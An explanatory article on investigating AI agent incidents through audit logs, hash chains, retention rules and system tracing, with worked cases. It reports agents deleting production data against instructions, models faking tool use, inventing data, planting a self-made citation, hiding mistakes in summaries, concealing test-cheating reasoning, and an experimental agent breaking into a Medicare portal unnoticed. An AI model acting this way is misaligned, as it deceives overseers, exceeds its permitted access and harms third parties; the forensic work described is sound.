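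Microsoft fixed the fault by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. When Datadog retested in November, two were missing again, including the one that records somebody disabling the conversation log. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog was still seeing it. A company that relies on such an event should deliberately trigger it from time to time and check that it appears in the log.

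### The Copilot audit-log fault

A receiving system's log is usually the best evidence of an action, but it can have gaps. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file without the file's name appearing in the customer's audit log.

Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log records a `CopilotInteraction` event that names the file. If the employee opens the file directly, it records a `FileAccessed` event instead, so an investigator has to search for both. Korman found that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log did not name the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential documents unnoticed.

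Korman came across the fault on 4 July while testing a product that reads the log, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He concludes that it could happen by chance, so even customers with no dishonest employees may have incomplete logs. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

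Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It didn't assign a CVE, the public number that identifies a vulnerability, and said it had no plans to inform customers. It first explained that customers didn't need to install anything. That is a reasonable basis for deciding when a flaw stops mattering once the vendor repairs it, but repairing a log doesn't restore the details it failed to record. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 needs to know that a missing file name from that month proves very little.

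The fix appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the writer asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record named the files. This was one test of one kind of request, but it closely repeats Korman's method.

The fault concealed access that the user already had. Copilot can open only what the signed-in user is allowed to open, as Office 365 for IT Pros points out. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) therefore misdescribes the fault where its explanation refers to "unauthorized access" to company data. heise online's *AI assistant* is more accurate in describing the result as an empty log entry.

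An investigator might still have found some of these cases through the copy of Copilot conversations that Microsoft 365 keeps in the user's mailbox for compliance. If that copy contained a summary of a confidential report but the audit log named no file, the mismatch would have shown that the log was incomplete.

### Hash-chained logs

One way to make alterations visible is to link the entries with a *hash*, a short value that software calculates from a piece of data. Even a small change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash-chained log, the calculation for each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

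```text
hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n-1, text of entry n)
```

Here is a chain of three entries with invented, shortened hashes:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria allows call_7Qm2 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Harness sends £1,840 to EXAMPLE-4471 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Bank replies with P-90313 | 7be2 | d905 |

If someone changes £1,840 to £184, the hash of entry 2 no longer matches the value stored in entry 3, 7be2. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then follows an entry whose hash is a41c.

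Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 2 and recalculating every hash after it. They can also delete entry 3, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The firm can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party. If that party holds d905 and the log no longer contains it, somebody has changed or shortened the log.

A hash chain can show that a log entry was altered, but not that one was omitted. If the harness never logs a payment, the chain remains valid. It also remains valid if an entry was incomplete when written, so it would not have revealed the missing names in Copilot's entries.

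To find omissions, the firm has to compare the log with someone else's record. If the bank lists 41 payments under the assistant's credential and the harness's log contains 40, the log is missing one. This works well for payments but much less well for actions that no outside party records. Pustozerova and colleagues call for tamper-resistant storage and treat the completeness of incident reports as an open research question.

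### How long the records last

A complete log is no use if its holder deletes it before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Providers revise these periods, so an investigator needs to know the terms that applied when the agent ran.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. The customer can still save its own copy of everything its harness sends and receives. If the customer doesn't, there may be no transcript. Either way, the provider's fuller record of tools it ran itself, such as web search, may be permanently lost.

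Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can access a user's shopping accounts. They also suggest offering zero retention only to customers who meet strict criteria.

The EU AI Act sets a legal minimum for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs that it controls, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

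These duties don't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, so a firm could comply without recording any tool call's arguments. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough to trace a slow attack, such as a false instruction that stays in an agent's memory from March until it causes a payment in October.

The duties also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An assistant that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't set a retention period for its logs and its owner would have to choose one.

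ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, may eventually supply some of the missing detail. It was still a draft in 2025 and the final requirements may differ, so a firm that wants to follow it should check which version it has.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

A full-content log contains whatever people told the agent and whatever the agent read, which may include salaries, medical details and trade secrets. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting this content in a general audit log would seriously violate users' privacy, because administrators could read it. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could read it too.

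Microsoft's compliance tool, Purview, treats a conversation's text separately from the fact that the conversation took place. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes an entry that shows the user, the time, the app and the files but no prompt. Either Purview never received the text, or the investigator's account lacks permission to read it. An investigator who sees a blank prompt should find out which is the case before reporting that no record exists.

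Fuller records also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros describes the law firm Redgrave's concern that if the records show Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot accessed them only briefly. This gives companies a reason to record less, although the same records might show that an agent never opened a disputed file.

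The size of the log depends heavily on how the harness saves the text. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model every time, so saving each input in full takes about 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes. Saving only the new material takes 100,000 tokens, about a fiftieth as much. The shorter log is enough to rebuild every input, as long as the harness also saves the new text whenever it compacts the conversation.

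Confidentiality mostly affects who can see the log. Ezell and colleagues propose that published incident reports contain redacted extracts, while developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Pustozerova and colleagues give another reason to keep published reports separate from the complete logs. If the law requires a company to report incidents in detail, an attacker could cause an incident to force confidential information into the report.

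A firm can also log some calls in more detail than others. It makes sense to keep the exact arguments and result of any call that could send, pay, delete or publish something, since these calls are few and the most likely to end in a dispute. For calls that only read, the firm can often leave out the content, but it should still record which file or message the agent opened. Otherwise, if salaries turn up in an email to a supplier, nobody will be able to tell whether the agent had read the payroll file.

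## Reconstructing what happened

People usually notice an agent's mistake by its effect, such as a supplier querying a second payment or customers finding that their bookings have gone. The investigation should start from that effect and work backwards, because someone who reads the transcript from the top and finds an alarming call can easily assume that it ran and did the damage.

### Working back from the effect

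The trace has six steps:

1. Find the effect in the receiving system's log, and note its time, its reference, the credential and any idempotency key.
2. Find the request that produced it in the harness's log. If the log doesn't contain the receiving system's reference, use the amount, the account and the time, after allowing for differences between clocks.
3. Use the call identifier to match the request to a tool call, and compare the arguments in the two.
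4. Look up the approval and the permission settings that applied at that moment.
5. Establish who issued the credential, what it allowed and how the agent came to hold it.
6. Read everything the harness had sent the model before the model produced the call.

A gap in the records is also evidence of what happened. If the bank lists a payment but the harness has no matching request, something other than the payment tool used the credential. It may have been an employee, another program, or the agent itself running a shell command. If the harness has a request but the transcript has no matching call, the harness's own code produced the request.

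The sixth step takes the most judgement. A good way to begin is to search the model's input for the first appearance of the incorrect detail. If a wrong account number first appears in a supplier's email, the email is the likely source. If it appears nowhere before the call, the model probably invented it or miscopied a real one.

Finding a prompt injection in the input doesn't prove that it caused the call, because the model might have made the same call anyway. An investigator can test this by running the model on the same input with and without the suspect text, repeating each version many times because the output varies between runs. If the model makes the call in 45 of 50 runs with the text and in none of 50 without it, the text almost certainly influenced the call. The test needs the exact input and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. Pustozerova and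 colleagues treat reproducing an incident and gathering forensic evidence as different goals. Reruns only show how a model tends to respond to an input, so an investigator still needs the logs to establish what it did during the incident.

Simon Willison traced the AI Village email in a similar way, starting from a message that had arrived and looking for the click that sent it. With this method, an investigator can explain only the effect they started from, so before closing the case they should list everything else the receiving system accepted under the same credential around that time.

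### A supplier paid twice

Here is an invented case. A supplier tells a firm that it has received £4,200 twice for invoice 3051. The bank's log has two entries:

```text
10:15:04  P-91207  accepted  GBP 4200.00  to EXAMPLE-8820
          credential key-0093  idempotency key 5f1c
10:15:34  P-91219  accepted  GBP 4200.00  to EXAMPLE-8820
          credential key-0093  idempotency key b83e
```

Both payments used the assistant's credential. They had different idempotency keys, so the bank's software correctly treated them as separate payments. The harness's tool log shows where the two requests came from:

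```text
10:15:03  call_9Kd4  attempt 1  send GBP 4200.00 to EXAMPLE-8820
          credential key-0093  idempotency key 5f1c
10:15:33  call_9Kd4  attempt 1  no reply after 30 seconds
10:15:33  call_9Kd4  attempt 2  send GBP 4200.00 to EXAMPLE-8820
          credential key-0093  idempotency key b83e
10:15:34  call_9Kd4  attempt 2  accepted, reference P-91219
```

The firm keeps approvals in a separate log:

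```text
10:15:02  call_9Kd4  "Pay GBP 4200.00 to EXAMPLE-8820, invoice 3051?"
          allowed by maria@firm.example
```

The transcript contains one call and one result:

```text
10:15:00  tool call    call_9Kd4  send_payment
          4200 GBP, EXAMPLE-8820, "Invoice 3051"
10:15:34  tool result  call_9Kd4
          "Payment accepted, bank reference P-91219"
```

The model produced one tool call for a payment, and Maria approved it. The bank accepted the first request within about a second, but its reply never reached the harness. Thirty seconds later the harness's retry code sent the request again with a new key instead of reusing `5f1c`, so the bank paid again.

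The retry code therefore caused the second payment. Neither a more capable model nor a more careful manager would have prevented it, because the model made only one call and the manager saw only one approval prompt. The fix is to create the key once, before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry.

Slightly different logs would have indicated a fault in a different part of the system. Two tool calls with different identifiers would mean the model had generated the call twice, perhaps because the harness had reported the timeout to it. Two transfers with the same idempotency key would mean the bank's software had failed to recognise a repeated request.

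### Removing one record at a time

The explanation above uses all four records. Taking them away one by one shows what each contributes.

| Missing record | What the other three show | Conclusion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's log | One call, one approval, two requests and one acceptance | The first request also led to a payment |
| Harness's tool log | One call, one approval and two transfers | The retry code sent the second request |
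| Approval log | One call, two requests and two transfers | A person agreed to this payment |
| Transcript | One approval, two requests with one call identifier, and two transfers | The model itself asked for this amount and account |

Without the bank's log, the firm could tell that the first attempt timed out but not whether the request reached the bank. It would have only the supplier's word that the money arrived twice.

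Losing the tool log does the most harm, because without it nobody can establish what caused the second payment. An employee or another program might have used `key-0093`. The 30-second gap suggests a timeout, since programmers often set timeouts to round numbers, but it doesn't prove one. Somebody would probably say that the AI had paid twice, and the transcript alone might not persuade them otherwise.

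Without the approval log, nobody can show that Maria agreed even to the first payment. This matters if the firm and the assistant's supplier later argue about who should bear the loss, but the log doesn't help explain why the payment happened twice.

If the transcript is lost, the firm can still explain the duplicate payment, because the two requests share a call identifier in the tool log, which indicates a single call. But the firm can no longer check whether the first payment was right. The account number might have come from the invoice or from a fraudster's email, and only the model's input would show which. If the tool log had also left out the call identifier, the firm couldn't rule out that the model had made two calls.

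### The agent's own account

Asking the agent would be quicker, but its answer can be wrong. In the case above, the assistant would probably answer that it had paid the supplier once, under reference P-91219. That would match its tool result, but P-91219 is the duplicate payment, and nothing in the model's input mentions the original, P-91207.

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a new answer from the text now in its input. It has no separate record of the computation that produced the earlier call. If the transcript is still in the input, the answer may summarise it well, but the investigator can read the transcript directly. Anything the answer adds about motives is a reconstruction, and a leading question such as "Why did you ignore your rules?" can shape it.

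The PocketOS "confession" is evidence of this weak kind. After the deletion the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", which Live Science used as a headline. This doesn't establish how the model had processed those principles when it produced the deletion command, or whether Cursor displayed an approval prompt. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". But the request that Railway's API received contained a valid token and no reason for the deletion, so this part of his account presumably comes from PocketOS or from the agent's own explanation.

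An agent can also be wrong about what the receiving system can do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The agent's statement was a guess about Replit's backups. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have overwritten the data, or rebuilt by hand what he could recover in minutes.

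Models sometimes report actions they never took. The research group Transluce found in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists related cases that OpenAI has since disclosed from its own training and testing. In one, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county used an exposed API key without authorisation and failed to get the figures. It then invented some and presented them as data from the requested source. A log of the tool results would have shown that the model never retrieved the figures.

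In another case on the list, a model used Python to work out correctly which lakes exceeded a certain size. When asked for a browser citation, it uploaded its own file to the internet, without the user's knowledge, so that it could cite the file beside the answer. A reader who checked the citation would have found a page that matched the answer, because the same agent had produced both.

Written summaries need the same caution. OpenAI reported that while it was training GPT-5.6 models, several instances put instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. OpenAI chose these examples because they were unexpected or concerning, so they don't show how often this happens. Still, they are reason enough not to accept an agent's summary in place of the record it summarises.

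Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the investigator's question can't have influenced it. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But such reasoning can be incomplete. They also cite a finding that when developers penalise reasoning about cheating in training, models can learn to leave it out while still cheating.

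An agent's account can still provide leads. If the agent says it found a token in a certain file, the investigator can check whether the file exists, whether it contained that token, and whether the harness logged a command that read it.

### How well models find the decisive step

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have tested whether models can do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark. It contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns on a question, such as one that requires searching the web. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the step where it made the *decisive error*.

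That term has an exact definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

```text
D(i, t) = 1   if Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
D(i, t) = 0   otherwise
```

The steps before t stay the same, and the later ones adjust to the correction. If several steps qualify, the benchmark counts the earliest. If an agent misreads a page at step 3 but recovers at step 5, the misreading is not a decisive mistake.

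The decisive error usually comes well before the point of action. At PocketOS, the output became an action when Railway accepted the deletion, but the decisive error may have been earlier, when the agent first treated a credential problem as one that deleting a volume could fix.

The experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own judgements and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion, so the benchmark's correct answers depend partly on opinion.

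Zhang and colleagues tried three methods: having the model read the whole log at once, having it read step by step and stop at the first step it judged to be a mistake of any kind, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On logs from Magentic-One, a more elaborate hand-built system, the best method found the exact step 8.77% of the time.

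Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may speak many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but choose the wrong step. In an incident with only one agent, such as the PocketOS deletion, naming the agent is trivial and only the accuracy figure for steps is useful.

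Newer models do somewhat better. *ReCast* (2026) tested the step-by-step method with GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Who&When and the newer TraceElephant benchmark. The models ranked the decisive step first in roughly 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs. These results are baselines for the paper's own trained method, so they show how general models perform when simply asked, not the best result of 2026. Even at 32%, an investigator who accepted the model's answer would start from the wrong step about two times in three.

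*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also reports a more lenient score that counts an answer as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the right one. This score may be more relevant for a person who intends to read the surrounding log anyway, since a near miss can still save them time.

Benchmark conditions can make the task easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues generally average results with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the answer by default, because people investigating real failures often don't have it. That is a fair concern for research questions, but it matters less for many incidents where the correct outcome is clear, as when everyone agrees that the supplier should have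 received one payment. Some benchmark failures are artificial, and *BLADE* (2026) removes data that reveals where the benchmark's makers inserted the error, since a method could otherwise use it to find the right step without any analysis.

These scores don't apply to the duplicate payment, because its transcript contains no mistake. A method that had to select a step would have wrongly attributed the error to a correct call by the model. These tools are useful for deciding what to read first, but only after someone has established that the fault is in the transcript.

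### Tracing what the operating system did

A harness's log can also omit what a script does after a tool call starts it. The harness may record only that it started the script and what the script printed. The operating system handles the script's actions on the machine, including starting programs, opening files and making network connections, so software that records those events can supply the missing details.

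*System-level tracing* combines these events with the model's traffic. AgentSight, a research tool from 2025, does this on Linux using eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system when chosen events occur. Messages between the harness and the model are normally encrypted, so the tool reads them where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It then matches each model response to the events that followed, using their timing, arguments and which program started which.

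An invented trace might look like this:

```text
14:20:01  model reply    run "python pay_all.py"
14:20:02  process 4120   started by harness: python pay_all.py
14:20:02  process 4120   opened suppliers.csv
14:20:02  process 4120   opened /home/dev/.bank-key
14:20:03  process 4120   connected to bank.example
```

The transcript would show only the first line. The others show that the script read a bank key from a developer's folder and contacted the bank. At PocketOS, a trace like this could have shown which program opened the file containing the token and when it connected to Railway.

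The method doesn't require the harness's developer to log anything, so it also works with an agent whose code the firm can't change. In the duplicate-payment case, it might have replaced the missing tool log, but only if it captured the contents of the requests. Programs often send several requests over one connection, so a list of connections could show a single connection for both payments.

Matching events to model output is partly inference. If an agent runs twenty commands at once, timing won't show which command caused which event. A job that the agent schedules for Friday night starts under the computer's scheduler rather than the harness, so the chain of programs doesn't link the job to the harness. A trace also covers only the machine it runs on, so it doesn't record tools that the model's provider runs. And it captures prompts, file names and possibly passwords in plain text, so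 the firm has to protect it at least as carefully as the transcript.

### The Medicare portal

Investigators can work backwards from an effect only after somebody has noticed it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and apparently nobody knew for almost two months.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions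 sent through the public reporting page, without a password. This happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, so many reports give the earlier date.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
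| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI discovered the breach through a review prompted by a different incident. In July its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs to see who else its agents had affected, and the review reached the Australian activity in mid-August. This explanation comes from OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The tabled documents support it. They also attribute the discovery to a retrospective review, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids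 full public glare* (2026) gives the same cause.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government caught the breach as it happened. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that AI companies' agents had carried out such actions largely without their developers knowing in real time. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if his company hadn't sent the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

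OpenAI therefore had to search in the opposite direction, starting from records of what its agents had done and looking for effects that nobody had reported. That is a much bigger job than tracing one payment. The continuing review covers about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. OpenAI said it was using its own models and about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It could find the June breach because it still had the June records. By 12 August, a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had none from that night.

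A search of this kind also finds attempts that had no effect, such as those blocked by the Institute of Health and Welfare's access controls. Sometimes the agent's records aren't enough to determine whether it did anything wrong. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from a health agency. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because this depended on the agency's policies.

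OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, which IT-Online reproduces, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have found more as it continued its review, or the two texts may use the word "credentials" differently. The server's logs could settle this if they recorded which files the agent read. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for how the company handled its response.

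Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it wasn't meant to. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The first warning in the Medicare case took 83 days.
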